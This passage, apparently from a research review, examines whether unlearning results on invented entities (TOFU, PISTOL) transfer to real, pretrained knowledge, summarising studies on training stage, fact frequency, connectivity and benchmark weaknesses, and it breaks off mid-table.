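Jain and colleagues mostly studied small models trained on artificial tasks. In one experiment, they trained a model to count certain letters in a string, with many examples for "a" and fewer, sometimes very few, for "b". They then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

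The model seems to have learned this shortcut when few of the pretraining examples involved "b". If the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a". A simple classifier could also predict the number of "a"s from the model's activations. These neurons are an example of the "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues describe.

They found something similar in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 updates, between 44% and 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on the method used to suppress twists. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining reached only 31%.

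These experiments tested abilities the model already had before fine-tuning. They fit Deeb and Roger's results for pretrained facts quite well, because unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning. If unlearning adds only a wrapper that stops the model from stating the facts, a little retraining should bring them back.

The counting results are weaker evidence about the birthdays. A model can count "b" by adding one to the result of an ability it already has, but no existing ability contains Aidan Li's birth year, so fine-tuning has to put that information into the weights. The change might still be small and easy to reverse, but experiments on new facts would have to show that.

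### Where a new fact goes

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) investigated where models store facts learned in fine-tuning. They generated 1,000 sets of facts about invented films, used templates to write ten texts for each set, and fine-tuned four models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, on these texts. A set might include two actors who appeared in the same film. The researchers then tested whether the models could name one actor after reading a sentence about the other.

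The experiment ran the pretrained model on each test sentence, with fine-tuned weights swapped in at selected points in the sentence. If the model can then name the correct actor, the swapped weights are enough to supply the fact. Swapping them in only at the first actor's name and the last word before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while swapping them in everywhere else restored almost none.

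The model seems to have two ways to retrieve the fact. It can add the information while reading the first actor's name, or look it up just before answering. Sometimes either way was enough alone.

To separate the facts from the skill of answering this kind of question, Nief and colleagues trained another model on texts of the same form that did not teach the relationships they were testing. They then transferred weights from the model that knew the facts into this one. For Llama and Gemma, most of the missing performance came back when they transferred two components at the last word:

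- the attention output matrix, which passes on information gathered from earlier words
- the feedforward networks, which process the information at each word separately, especially those in the last quarter of the model

The rest of the attention mechanism mattered little as long as the model had learned the general task. So fine-tuning seems to teach a model some things that help with all the facts, such as where to look for a name, and other things specific to each fact.

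Some of the information sits in late layers, but the model can also add it much earlier, while reading the first name, so the experiment does not show that new facts are shallow. Nief and colleagues point out that earlier research found models adding pretrained facts to names in the same way. They did not try to unlearn anything, so they cannot say whether facts in these components are easier to erase. They also fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rewrites of each, and found a similar but weaker pattern, so the results don't depend entirely on template sentences.

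### A change shared by all the entities

If knowledge of all the invented entities depends on a shared part of the fine-tuning update, removing the knowledge of one could damage the model's knowledge of the others. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports such a shared part in models fine-tuned on a single topic or task.

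In one study, researchers ran each model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in its activations over the first few tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average difference often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it pointed to words such as "culinary". Scaling up the difference and adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write about baking in reply to unrelated requests. Across 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent with this information identified the general topic or purpose of the fine-tuning 91% of the time. The best agent without it, which could send each model up to 50 prompts, succeeded 39% of the time.

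Minder and colleagues think the models overfit. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards baking all the time. To test this, they removed the lean from the fine-tuned models while leaving everything else in place:

$$\tilde h = P\,h_{\text{before}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar d\,\bar d^{\top}}{\lVert\bar d\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{ft}}$ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, and $P$ picks out the part of the activations that lies along $\bar d$. The formula resets that part to its value before fine-tuning. The reset made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, which is expected if the lean is a form of overfitting. The result for Gemma on web text was unclear,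 because almost any such replacement disrupted that model.

TOFU's training file is narrow in the same way, since it consists entirely of questions and answers about invented authors. A model fine-tuned on it may learn a general lean towards such answers, as well as the facts about each author. Simple vector arithmetic shows how this could cause damage. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on the answers about author $i$, and suppose that

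$$g_i = u + d_i$$

where $u$ is the same for every author and $d_i$ is specific to one. Suppose also that all these parts are at right angles to each other. A small gradient ascent step on author $j$ moves the weights by $\eta g_j$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and raises the loss for another author $k$ by about

$$\eta\, g_j \cdot g_k = \eta\lVert u\rVert^2$$

The loss for author $j$ rises by $\eta(\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert d_j\rVert^2)$. If $\lVert u\rVert^2 = 1$ and $\lVert d_j\rVert^2 = 3$, every other author's loss rises a quarter as fast as the target's. The loss on a trivia question hardly changes if its gradient is at right angles to both $u$ and $d_j$. This matches Ma and colleagues' finding that removing one invented author damaged knowledge of the others more than it damaged knowledge from pretraining. Their retain set was trivia, so it would have done little to protect $u$.

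But this explanation is an inference, because Minder and colleagues did not run unlearning, and Ma and colleagues did not look for a shared change in the weights. Kawakami and colleagues offer the related hypothesis that each round of removal alters parameters the model also needs for other tasks, which would explain the collapse they saw after several removals in a row.

A more direct test would unlearn one author and then restore only the shared part. If correct answers about the other authors came back, the explanation would be much stronger. Another test would mix ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, adding one web document for every ten about the false facts weakened the lean considerably, and adding two for every one nearly removed its effect on what the models wrote. If the lean causes the damage, unlearning one author from a model trained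 on such a mixture should do less harm to what it learned about the others. The mixture can also make the model learn the facts less well, as it did most clearly for Llama, so a fair test must check that the models trained with and without web text had learned about the authors equally well before unlearning.

Gradient difference probably erased much of what was specific to each person, as well as damaging the shared change $u$. If it had damaged only $u$, retraining on most of the random birthdays should have rebuilt $u$ and brought back the rest, but the rest stayed lost.

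### Facts that fine-tuning teaches more thoroughly

The lean towards one topic is also specific to fine-tuning on narrow data. Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace after the kind of broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. How deeply a model learns a new fact may likewise depend on the training data.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught false facts to Llama 3.3 70B much more thoroughly than TOFU does. For each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents of many kinds, such as news articles and textbook passages, all set in a world where the fact was true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents and fine-tuned with LoRA. One of the false facts was that cakes are usually baked at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

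Besides repeating the sentence, the model used the higher temperature in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment costs. For most of the 24 facts, it also stuck to its answer when another model argued against it over four turns. Telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense made only a small difference. The model's activations for many of the false statements resembled those for true ones.

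Facts that contradict basic knowledge were weaker. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could point out the error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Training on many kinds of documents also made the facts carry over to new situations much better than training on paraphrases of a single description.

By this standard, TOFU trains the model only lightly, showing it 100 short answers about each author, counting repeats. The resulting knowledge may well be shallower than what Slocum and colleagues produced, even though both come from fine-tuning. Knowledge of the woman's details may be somewhere in between, since a few pages might describe her in different words, but nobody would have written thousands of documents to teach the model about her.

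However, Slocum and colleagues challenged their models with arguments and instructions, not with further training. A model can keep stating a false fact when challenged and still lose it after a few updates of gradient ascent. The model from before fine-tuning also still exists, so subtracting the fine-tuning update would remove even a thoroughly learned fact. Running the same unlearning methods on facts taught as in TOFU and on facts taught in this more varied way would show whether thorough teaching makes fine-tuned knowledge harder to remove.

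## Other differences between invented and real entities

Besides being learned at a different stage, a celebrity appears in the training data far more often than a TOFU author, in more varied wordings, and alongside many more people and places. Most of the comparisons so far change all of these at once, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the training stage. A few experiments hold the stage fixed and vary something else.

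### How often the model saw a fact

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether frequent facts are harder to remove. They started with small models trained from scratch, so that they could control how often each fact appeared. They invented 10,000 people, wrote a short biography of each from templates, and made six questions per person about details such as birthday, university and employer. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on all the biographies but on the questions about only half of the people. About a sixth of the people had ten times as many biographies in the training data as the others. By the end of training, the models scored about 80% on questions they had never seen, both for these people and for the rest.

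Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned the answers to questions about one group at a time. They tested the model both on the questions and on completing a biography that stopped just before the relevant fact. When they unlearned employers in the smallest model, the question score fell below 20% for both groups, but the biography score stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent group than for the infrequent one. A variant of NPO gave a similar result. Refusal training left the biography score above 98% for both groups.

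All of these people are invented and the model learned about all of them in the same training run, so neither factor can explain the difference. Frequency may not fully explain it, though, because the researchers drew new templates for the extra biographies. The training data therefore described the people who appeared more often in more varied wording too.

In the two larger models, unlearning suppressed the answers to questions but left more of the biography knowledge in place. This might mean knowledge gets harder to erase as models grow, but unlearning in these models also used a lower learning rate and a heavier weight on the retain set, which could have protected the biographies.

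For a test on real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, whose pretraining corpus is public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. They sorted each type of fact into three equal groups by this count, then unlearned up to 100 facts from the lowest or the highest group, with the middle group as the retain set. The median counts show how far apart the groups were:

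| Type of fact | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |
| Mixed facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 |

For a similar loss of general performance, OLMo's answers about the frequent facts generally deteriorated less, though sometimes they deteriorated as much. In a second test, the model read a question with its correct answer and had to judge the pair true or false, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "true" and "false". For frequent facts, this score stayed above 99% of its starting level, even when the model no longer produced the answer itself. A tester who reads only the model's answers would therefore report successful unlearning in cases where these probabilities show almost none.

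Every pair in the true-or-false test comes from the forget set and is correct, so a model that tends to answer "True" would score well without knowing anything. That tendency can't fully explain the scores, because they fell further for infrequent facts than for frequent ones.

The two kinds of measure also gave different results for collateral damage. OLMo got worse at answering unrelated questions in its own words, but its scores did not fall on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, which depend on the probabilities of given options. The models in the DUET experiments may therefore have suffered some damage even though their MMLU and HellaSwag scores were stable.

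The OLMo experiment separates frequency from other properties less cleanly than the GPT-2 one. China appears in more texts than Aruba, but it is also connected to more of the model's other knowledge. The count is rough too, since a passage can mention both China and Beijing without saying that one is the capital of the other. The facts in the lowest-frequency group are also not very rare. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, are in that group and appear together 44,341 times. A private individual with one Wikipedia article would appear far less often, as does a TOFU author, whose facts the model is trained on five times each.

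How often a fact appears in training also only loosely determines how well a model knows it. *LMEnt* (2025) compared checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart and counted how often each fact appeared in between. The models learned about 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. A model may therefore know one fact much better than another that appeared equally often.

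### Popular facts in UNLamb

The group behind DUET also built a benchmark around popularity, called UNLamb. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, took 11,600 questions about real facts and ranked them by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on all of the facts with LoRA, then removed either the most or the least popular ones. These are the ROUGE scores for the 8-billion-parameter model when they removed 10% of the facts:

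| Facts removed | Scored on | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Removed facts | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Rare | Kept facts | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Popular | Removed facts | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Popular | Kept facts | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove, but their results vary by unlearning method. Popular facts were harder to remove than rare ones with gradient difference and RMU. Gradient ascent and NPO removed far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, and also damaged more of the facts that the model should have kept.

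For each point that gradient ascent took off the kept facts, it took about 2.8 points off the removed facts when they were rare and only 1.4 when they were popular, which suggests that popularity made the trade-off worse. For NPO, the figures are 3.9 and 3.7, so popularity made hardly any difference. These ratios are rough because damage does not grow steadily as unlearning continues, but they do not support a general rule that popular facts are harder to remove.

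With Gemma-7B, by contrast, gradient ascent lowered the score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but lowered the score on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. As in DUET, the effect of popularity depends on the model.

UNLamb also confounds a fact's popularity with the stage at which the model learned it. Before any fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.54 on the most popular 15% of the facts and 0.05 on the least popular 15%. Fine-tuning raised both scores above 0.97. The model must have learned most of the rare facts in fine-tuning, but it had already learned many of the popular ones in pretraining. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from popularity or from the training stage.

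The comparison of model sizes has a similar problem. Borisiuk and colleagues report that the effect of popularity becomes clear only in the largest model. But even after fine-tuning, the models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters scored just 0.16 and 0.21 on the rare facts, which left little to unlearn. The researchers say this limits the conclusions they can draw from the smaller models.

### Connections between facts

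Facts about a celebrity are connected to facts about spouses, colleagues, employers and home towns, while each TOFU author is almost isolated. *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of such connections using PISTOL, the set of contracts between invented companies later used to test LUNAR. The model learned all the contracts in fine-tuning, and each contract had the same number of randomly chosen details. This kept the training stage and the exposure to each detail fixed while the number of connections varied.

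In one dataset, company A had eight contracts and company B had seven, including one with each other. Company C had only one, with A. The researchers removed either the A–B contract or the A–C contract, using the same settings for both. The table gives the deviation scores for Llama2-7B, where lower is better:

| Method | A–C (few connections) | A–B (many connections) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 33.1 | 54.4 |
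| Gradient difference | 29.4 | 65.6 |
| KL minimisation | 54.6 | 70.3 |
| Refusal training | 25.1 | 31.6 |
| NPO | 37.8 | 39.8 |

The well-connected contract was harder to remove with all five methods, although the difference was small for NPO. Results for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B were similar, except for KL minimisation on Mistral. In a second dataset, each group had ten companies, with either 9, 21 or 45 contracts between them. Gradient ascent's score on Llama rose from 43.0 with 9 contracts to 46.9 with 21 and 57.6 with 45, whereas refusal training's score stayed between 22 and 23.

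So connections can make unlearning harder even when the model learned everything in fine-tuning. If the same applies to pretrained knowledge, part of the apparent difference between pretraining and fine-tuning exists because celebrities have more connections than invented authors.

Connections made less difference within TOFU. Qiu and colleagues compared three authors from the United States, which has nine authors in the dataset, with authors who were the only ones from their country. Under gradient ascent, the deviation scores were 40.8 for the American authors and 37.4 for the others. Rewriting half of the American authors' questions to describe friendships, collaborations and other ties to five fellow authors only widened the gap from 3.4 to 5.9. A few added relationships may not be enough to make an invented author resemble a real one.

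They also report that the effect extends to pretraining data, but the experiment doesn't test this. They gave one company in the densest group the name and address of either Goldman Sachs or William Shakespeare, then removed one of its contracts. The model knew the names from pretraining but learned the contract's invented details in fine-tuning, so the experiment tests what happens when a new fact is attached to a famous name. Under gradient ascent on Llama, the contract was slightly harder to remove with the name Goldman Sachs (62.1) than with Shakespeare (58.2) or in the original dense group (57.6). On Mistral, the contract was much easier to remove with Shakespeare's name (28.4) than in the original group (40.5), so a famous name does not always make removal harder.

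In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) studied facts that come from pretraining, using questions about Harry Potter and about US senators. They built a network of the people, places and things that occur together in the source texts, and scored a question higher if it named more of them, especially ones close to the central figures. Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions better, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the correlation became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so higher-scoring questions tended to get worse answers. After unlearning with a method that trains the model on generic continuations, the correlation weakened but stayed positive.

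The negative correlation seems to contradict the PISTOL result, where gradient ascent removed less of the well-connected contract. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly. This could reconcile the two findings, because PISTOL's forget set was a single contract, and most of the facts connected to it were meant to be kept.

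However, their score describes the question more than the fact. Rewording one Harry Potter question raised it from 1.37 to 71.2. To test for causation, they rewrote questions to name more or fewer connected things and found that the answers changed as the correlations predicted. This shows that a question's wording affects recall after unlearning, but not what would happen if the model had learned a fact with more or fewer connections. Testing that would require changing the training data.

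Connections matter in another way when a model can work out a removed fact from others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) defines "deep" unlearning to cover this. Let $u(t)$ be the model's confidence in a fact $t$ after unlearning. A path $P$ is a chain of facts that together support the removed fact $e$, and its confidence is that of its weakest link:

$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t)$$

Unlearning is deep if $u(e)$ is at or below a threshold $\gamma$ and so is $C(P)$ for every path $P$ under consideration. It is superficial if only $u(e)$ meets the threshold.

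Suppose a model no longer outputs the town where the woman lives, and its confidence in the town has fallen to 0.1. It still has a confidence of 0.9 that she teaches at a certain school and 0.8 that the school is in that town. The path through these two facts has a confidence of 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.3 the unlearning is superficial. The company can't reasonably remove the school's location, so it has to remove the fact that she teaches there. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests for such paths by having a language model rate, from 0 to 5, how well a set of facts supports the removed one.

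Removing all 20 question-answer pairs about a TOFU author should break any chain of inference that runs through a fact about that author. Little can be inferred from PISTOL's contract details because they are random. Both benchmarks therefore mostly leave out this kind of connection between facts.

### Confidence and wording

Ma and colleagues used 20 questions per person for both invented authors and celebrities, but this does not make the two groups equally well known to the model. They kept a question about a celebrity only if the model's most likely answer was correct, so an answer with a probability of 0.4 could pass as well as one with 0.99. They did not filter the questions about invented authors this way.

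Before unlearning, their chat model assigned a length-adjusted probability of 0.87 to the answers to trivia learned in pretraining, compared with 0.99 for TOFU answers. But it ranked the paraphrased true answer first for 89% of the trivia questions and only about 66% of the TOFU ones. Some of this difference in ranking may be because the false answers to the trivia questions were easier to reject.

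The probabilities are hard to compare across answers of different lengths. With a length-adjusted probability of 0.87, a three-token answer has a total probability of $0.87^3$, or about 0.66, and a 20-token answer has a total probability of about 0.06. TOFU answers also repeat words from the questions, which raises their length-adjusted probabilities.

A higher starting confidence does not by itself explain why models forget invented entities faster. When a model picks a token, it gives each candidate a score $z$ and converts the scores into probabilities. For the correct token, with probability $p$,

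$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

Gradient ascent first pushes the answer's score down with a strength of $1 - p$. This is 0.01 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.13 when $p = 0.87$, so the first push is 13 times weaker for the more confident answer. Common training algorithms reduce this difference by rescaling their updates, but confidence alone should, if anything, delay the removal of invented facts.

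A difference in wording is a more likely explanation. Tests on TOFU usually use the same question-answer pairs for teaching, unlearning and scoring, so the ROUGE score falls as soon as the model stops reproducing the memorised sentence. For a real celebrity, the model learned the facts from articles and other documents, but the unlearning uses questions that were probably never in the training data.

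The GPT-2 experiment had this mismatch, because the model learned the facts from biographies but the unlearning used new questions. Afterwards, the model stopped answering the questions but could still complete many of the biographies. All the people were invented, so this resistance to unlearning did not depend on the facts being real. The type of question can also hide differences. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, and a model that has forgotten everything can still guess these correctly half of the time.

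### Separating the causes

An experiment that separates the training stage from these other differences needs four groups of facts: real and invented ones learned in pretraining, and real and invented ones learned in fine-tuning. Existing studies fill the four cells unevenly:

| | Learned in pretraining | Learned in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Celebrities in the tests by Ma and colleagues and Kawakami and colleagues; real people and landmarks in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*; Deeb and Roger's three sets of pretrained facts; OLMo facts in the tests by Krishnan and colleagues | Most of the rare facts in the UNLamb tests by Borisiuk and colleagues; DUET covers only facts that the model already knew |
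| Invented | Biographies in the GPT-2 tests by Krishnan and colleagues | TOFU authors; PISTOL contracts; Deeb and Roger's birthdays; the invented people and landmarks in the other comparisons |

Most direct comparisons set the top left cell against the bottom right one, which changes both factors together. Let $f$ be the share of facts that a model loses under a fixed unlearning procedure. The gap between those two cells is the sum of two effects:

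$$f_{\text{inv,ft}} - f_{\text{real,pre}} = (f_{\text{inv,ft}} - f_{\text{inv,pre}}) + (f_{\text{inv,pre}} - f_{\text{real,pre}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the training stage on invented facts, and the second is the effect of being invented. Suppose unlearning removes 70% of the invented facts learned in fine-tuning and 30% of the real facts learned in pretraining. The training stage accounts for 35 points of this 40-point gap if unlearning removes 35% of the invented facts learned in pretraining, but only 5 points if it removes 65%. Real facts learned in fine-tuning give a second estimate of the stage's effect, and a large difference between the two estimates would mean that the stage matters more for one kind of fact.

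The GPT-2 models can't supply the missing number because they are tiny by current standards and were trained only on the biographies and questions, so they had little knowledge of anything besides the invented people. Pretraining a model on an ordinary corpus with invented people added would be a better way to get that number.

Real facts learned only in fine-tuning are hard to find for a different reason. A model that fails to answer a question may still hold part of the fact from pretraining. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) distinguishes reinforcing partly encoded facts from teaching facts that the model lacks. UNLamb's rare facts may include both kinds. Facts about events after the model's pretraining data ends would be safer to use.

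Equal exposure means showing the model each fact equally often and in the same range of wordings. This may not produce equal knowledge, because the model can forget a pretrained fact during later training. If testers instead match how well the model knows the facts, by checking each one in several wordings, the pretrained facts will probably need more exposure. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the result depends on this choice.

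Testers would also need to vary how many connections each entity has to others, which is part of what makes an entity "real" to a model. They could link half of the invented people to one another and to real towns and employers, and leave the other half isolated. The dataset in *Unlearning That Lasts* covers real but niche topics such as the Cod Wars. These have fewer connections than Harry Potter, so they match invented people more closely than celebrities do. One pretraining run could include invented people who vary widely in how often they appear and how many connections they have, and testers could then remove each person from a fresh copy of the same model.

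## What a result on invented entities can and cannot show

Without an experiment like that, anyone who applies a TOFU result to a real person makes two independent assumptions: that the test correctly measures whether information about the invented author is gone from the model, and that the same method would work about as well on a real person.

### Whether the test measures removal

A filter can solve TOFU almost perfectly without removing any knowledge from the model. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, wrote one that searches each question and answer for the full names of the authors to be forgotten and replaces the answer with an apology if it finds one. It blocked every answer about those authors on the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% on the largest, where one question-answer pair gives only a surname. The answers about the other authors were all still correct.

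The filter works because nearly every TOFU pair contains an author's full name. For the woman in the earlier example, it would also block answers about other people who share her name, and let through a passage that describes her without naming her. The filter doesn't really meet TOFU's own standard either, because a reference model would make up an answer instead of apologising.

Thaker and colleagues also asked about two authors in one prompt, one the model should have forgotten and one it should still know. A reference model gets the first question wrong and the second right. A model trained to refuse declined to answer either. In one example, the classifier-based system by Liu and colleagues answered both correctly, revealing information it was supposed to hide. Over the whole test, both methods gave much worse answers about retained authors when the prompt also mentioned a forgotten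 one. Gradient ascent was hardly affected, though its answers were worse to begin with. Ordinary TOFU questions concern one author each, so a method can score well just by separating questions about forgotten authors from questions about retained ones.

These weaknesses matter because many papers depend on a few benchmarks. Thaker and colleagues looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Their creators had warned about the limits of both benchmarks, but most papers that used them treated the scores as reliable measures of success.

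Tests that retrain the model can err in the opposite direction, making unlearning look less effective than it was. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although facts about one invented person should not help with questions about another. The questions or their false options must therefore contain clues. Retraining an unlearned model on some TOFU authors could raise its score on others even if it had kept nothing about them. Giving a reference model the same retraining would show how much of the rise comes from guessing, as Deeb and Roger did with their birthday dataset.

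Feng and colleagues argue that even a prompt can supply answers. One attack puts 100 optimised tokens in front of each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this prefix can carry up to $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000$, or about 1,500 bits. The correct options for 55% of WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions amount to about 1,430 bits, at two bits each, so they could fit in the prefix. To test the idea, they trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on that model using seven of the questions. The same prefix raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have carried answers from the overfitted model, or it may have drawn out knowledge already in the original model. A tester could settle this for TOFU by attacking a model that was never trained on its invented authors. WMDP has no equivalent control, because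 there is no copy of Llama trained without biology.

The form of the questions also matters. In another WMDP experiment, Feng and colleagues found that a model tended to relearn from fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025), which also uses WMDP, concludes that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success because it ignores what the model writes in its own words. These problems would remain even if every benchmark used real knowledge. Rezaei and colleagues found a further problem with TOFU's main score, forget quality, which was so sensitive, and often so low, that they moved it to an appendix.

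### When failure is strong evidence

Fine-tuned knowledge is often easier to remove than pretraining knowledge, so a method that fails on invented entities seems unlikely to work on pretraining knowledge. If the measurement is sound, failure on invented entities therefore seems to be strong evidence about a method, and success only weak evidence.

It is widely accepted that success at unlearning fine-tuned knowledge, such as facts about invented entities, may not carry over to pretraining knowledge. Kawakami and colleagues criticised TOFU, MUSE and MLLMU for testing only fine-tuned knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* warns that good results may not transfer, and Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about their own TOFU results in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*.

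Failure on invented entities would imply failure on pretrained knowledge only if invented entities were easier in every way that affects the score. A method also has to preserve what the model knows about other people, and Ma and colleagues found that knowledge of other invented authors can be fragile. A method might therefore fail on TOFU because of damage it would not do to pretrained knowledge.

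Bayes' rule shows how much difference this can make. Let $W$ mean that a method works on real people and $\bar W$ that it does not. After a failed test, the odds are

$$\frac{P(W \mid \text{fail})}{P(\bar W \mid \text{fail})} = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid W)}{P(\text{fail} \mid \bar W)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(\bar W)}$$

Suppose half of all methods are good, meaning that they work on real people. If 5% of the good methods and 40% of the bad ones fail on invented entities, a failure lowers the probability that a method is good from 50% to 11%, while a pass raises it only to 61%. People expect this pattern, in which a failure is more informative than a pass. But fragile neighbours could make more methods fail. If 40% of the good methods and 60% of the bad ones fail, a failure lowers the probability only to 40%, which is a poor reason to discard a method.

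How a method failed therefore matters. A method that can't make the model forget an invented author will probably struggle with a real one, provided the tester tried several learning rates, which mattered a lot in the DUET experiments. A large loss of general ability is also a bad sign, because Kawakami and colleagues saw far larger losses when they removed real people. Damage to other invented authors is weaker evidence, so before rejecting a method for low model utility, it helps to check which of the nine measurements fell.

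### One method on real and invented people

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) tests the same methods on 30 real people and on 20 TOFU authors added by fine-tuning. The paper's own method, given only a name, prompts the model for facts about the person as triplets, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort), and keeps those that the original model confirms. It then applies gradient ascent or NPO to the last part of each triplet, and separately to longer descriptions that the original model wrote. It prompts for new triplets on every pass, so it can find facts that earlier passes missed.

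The researchers tested whether the model could name a person from a description and give a detail about a named person. They used only questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning, so every score started at 100%. They chose the number of passes separately for each person, which reduces the risk that a single setting favoured one kind of knowledge. The table shows how many details about other people the model still got right, and how many points it lost on average across seven tests of general ability.

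| Model | Method | Details kept, real people (%) | Details kept, invented people (%) | General loss, real people | General loss, invented people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Gradient ascent | 12.4 | 67.9 | 17.2 | 2.6 |
| Mistral-7B | NPO | 31.4 | 61.3 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Triplets with gradient ascent | 84.0 | 69.4 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Triplets with NPO | 84.5 | 83.5 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
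| Llama3.1-8B | Gradient ascent | 20.6 | 4.1 | 14.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | NPO | 61.1 | 17.4 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Triplets with gradient ascent | 70.3 | 61.1 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Triplets with NPO | 76.8 | 70.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Gradient ascent and both versions of the triplet method brought the scores for the removed person to zero in every case, so their effects on other knowledge can be compared at the same measured level of forgetting. The DUET experiments did not allow this comparison. NPO left some details in place, most of all for real people on Llama, which still got 19.8% right.

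On Llama, gradient ascent damaged knowledge of other people more when those people were invented than when they were real, which agrees with Ma and colleagues. On Mistral, it did much more damage when they were real. A test on invented people can therefore make a method's retention look worse or better than it would be for real people, depending on the model.

The results for general ability are more consistent. Every method reduced it more in both models when the target was real, which supports Kawakami and colleagues, though the gaps are much smaller than theirs. Part of the gap for plain gradient ascent and NPO may come from the text they used, which was Wikipedia articles for real people and short passages made from TOFU answers for invented people. The triplet method used text the model itself had generated in both cases, and its gaps are only about two or three points.

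The triplet method kept the most details in all four comparisons, so it led on both invented and real people, but the size of its lead differed. With gradient ascent on Mistral, using triplets preserved 71.6 more points of detail about other people when they were real, but only 1.5 more when they were invented. Testing only on TOFU's invented authors would therefore have shown almost no benefit on this measure. Also on Mistral, plain NPO preserved more than plain gradient ascent about real people but less about invented ones.

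### Whether rankings carry over

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more striking reversal, from a comparison of five knowledge-editing methods with gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and refusal training. Knowledge editing usually corrects or updates a chosen fact in a model, but Li and colleagues used it for unlearning by replacing the answers with refusals such as "I don't know".

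For pretrained knowledge, they used TOFU's 217 questions about real authors and world facts. For fine-tuned knowledge, they used 400 questions about the invented contracts in PISTOL. They combined forgetting and retention in one score:

$$1 - \text{ROUGE}_{\text{forget}} + \text{ROUGE}_{\text{retain}}$$

A perfect combined score is 2. A model that has forgotten everything scores 1, as does one that has kept everything perfectly. The main experiment removed 40 pretrained facts but only 20 fine-tuned ones. Li and colleagues also report results for the missing sizes on Llama2-7B, which allows a comparison between equal numbers of facts. The table gives the combined scores, calculated from their ROUGE results, for the four unlearning methods and the two strongest editing methods, WISE and AlphaEdit.

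| Method | Pretrained, 20 removed | Fine-tuned, 20 removed | Pretrained, 40 removed | Fine-tuned, 40 removed |
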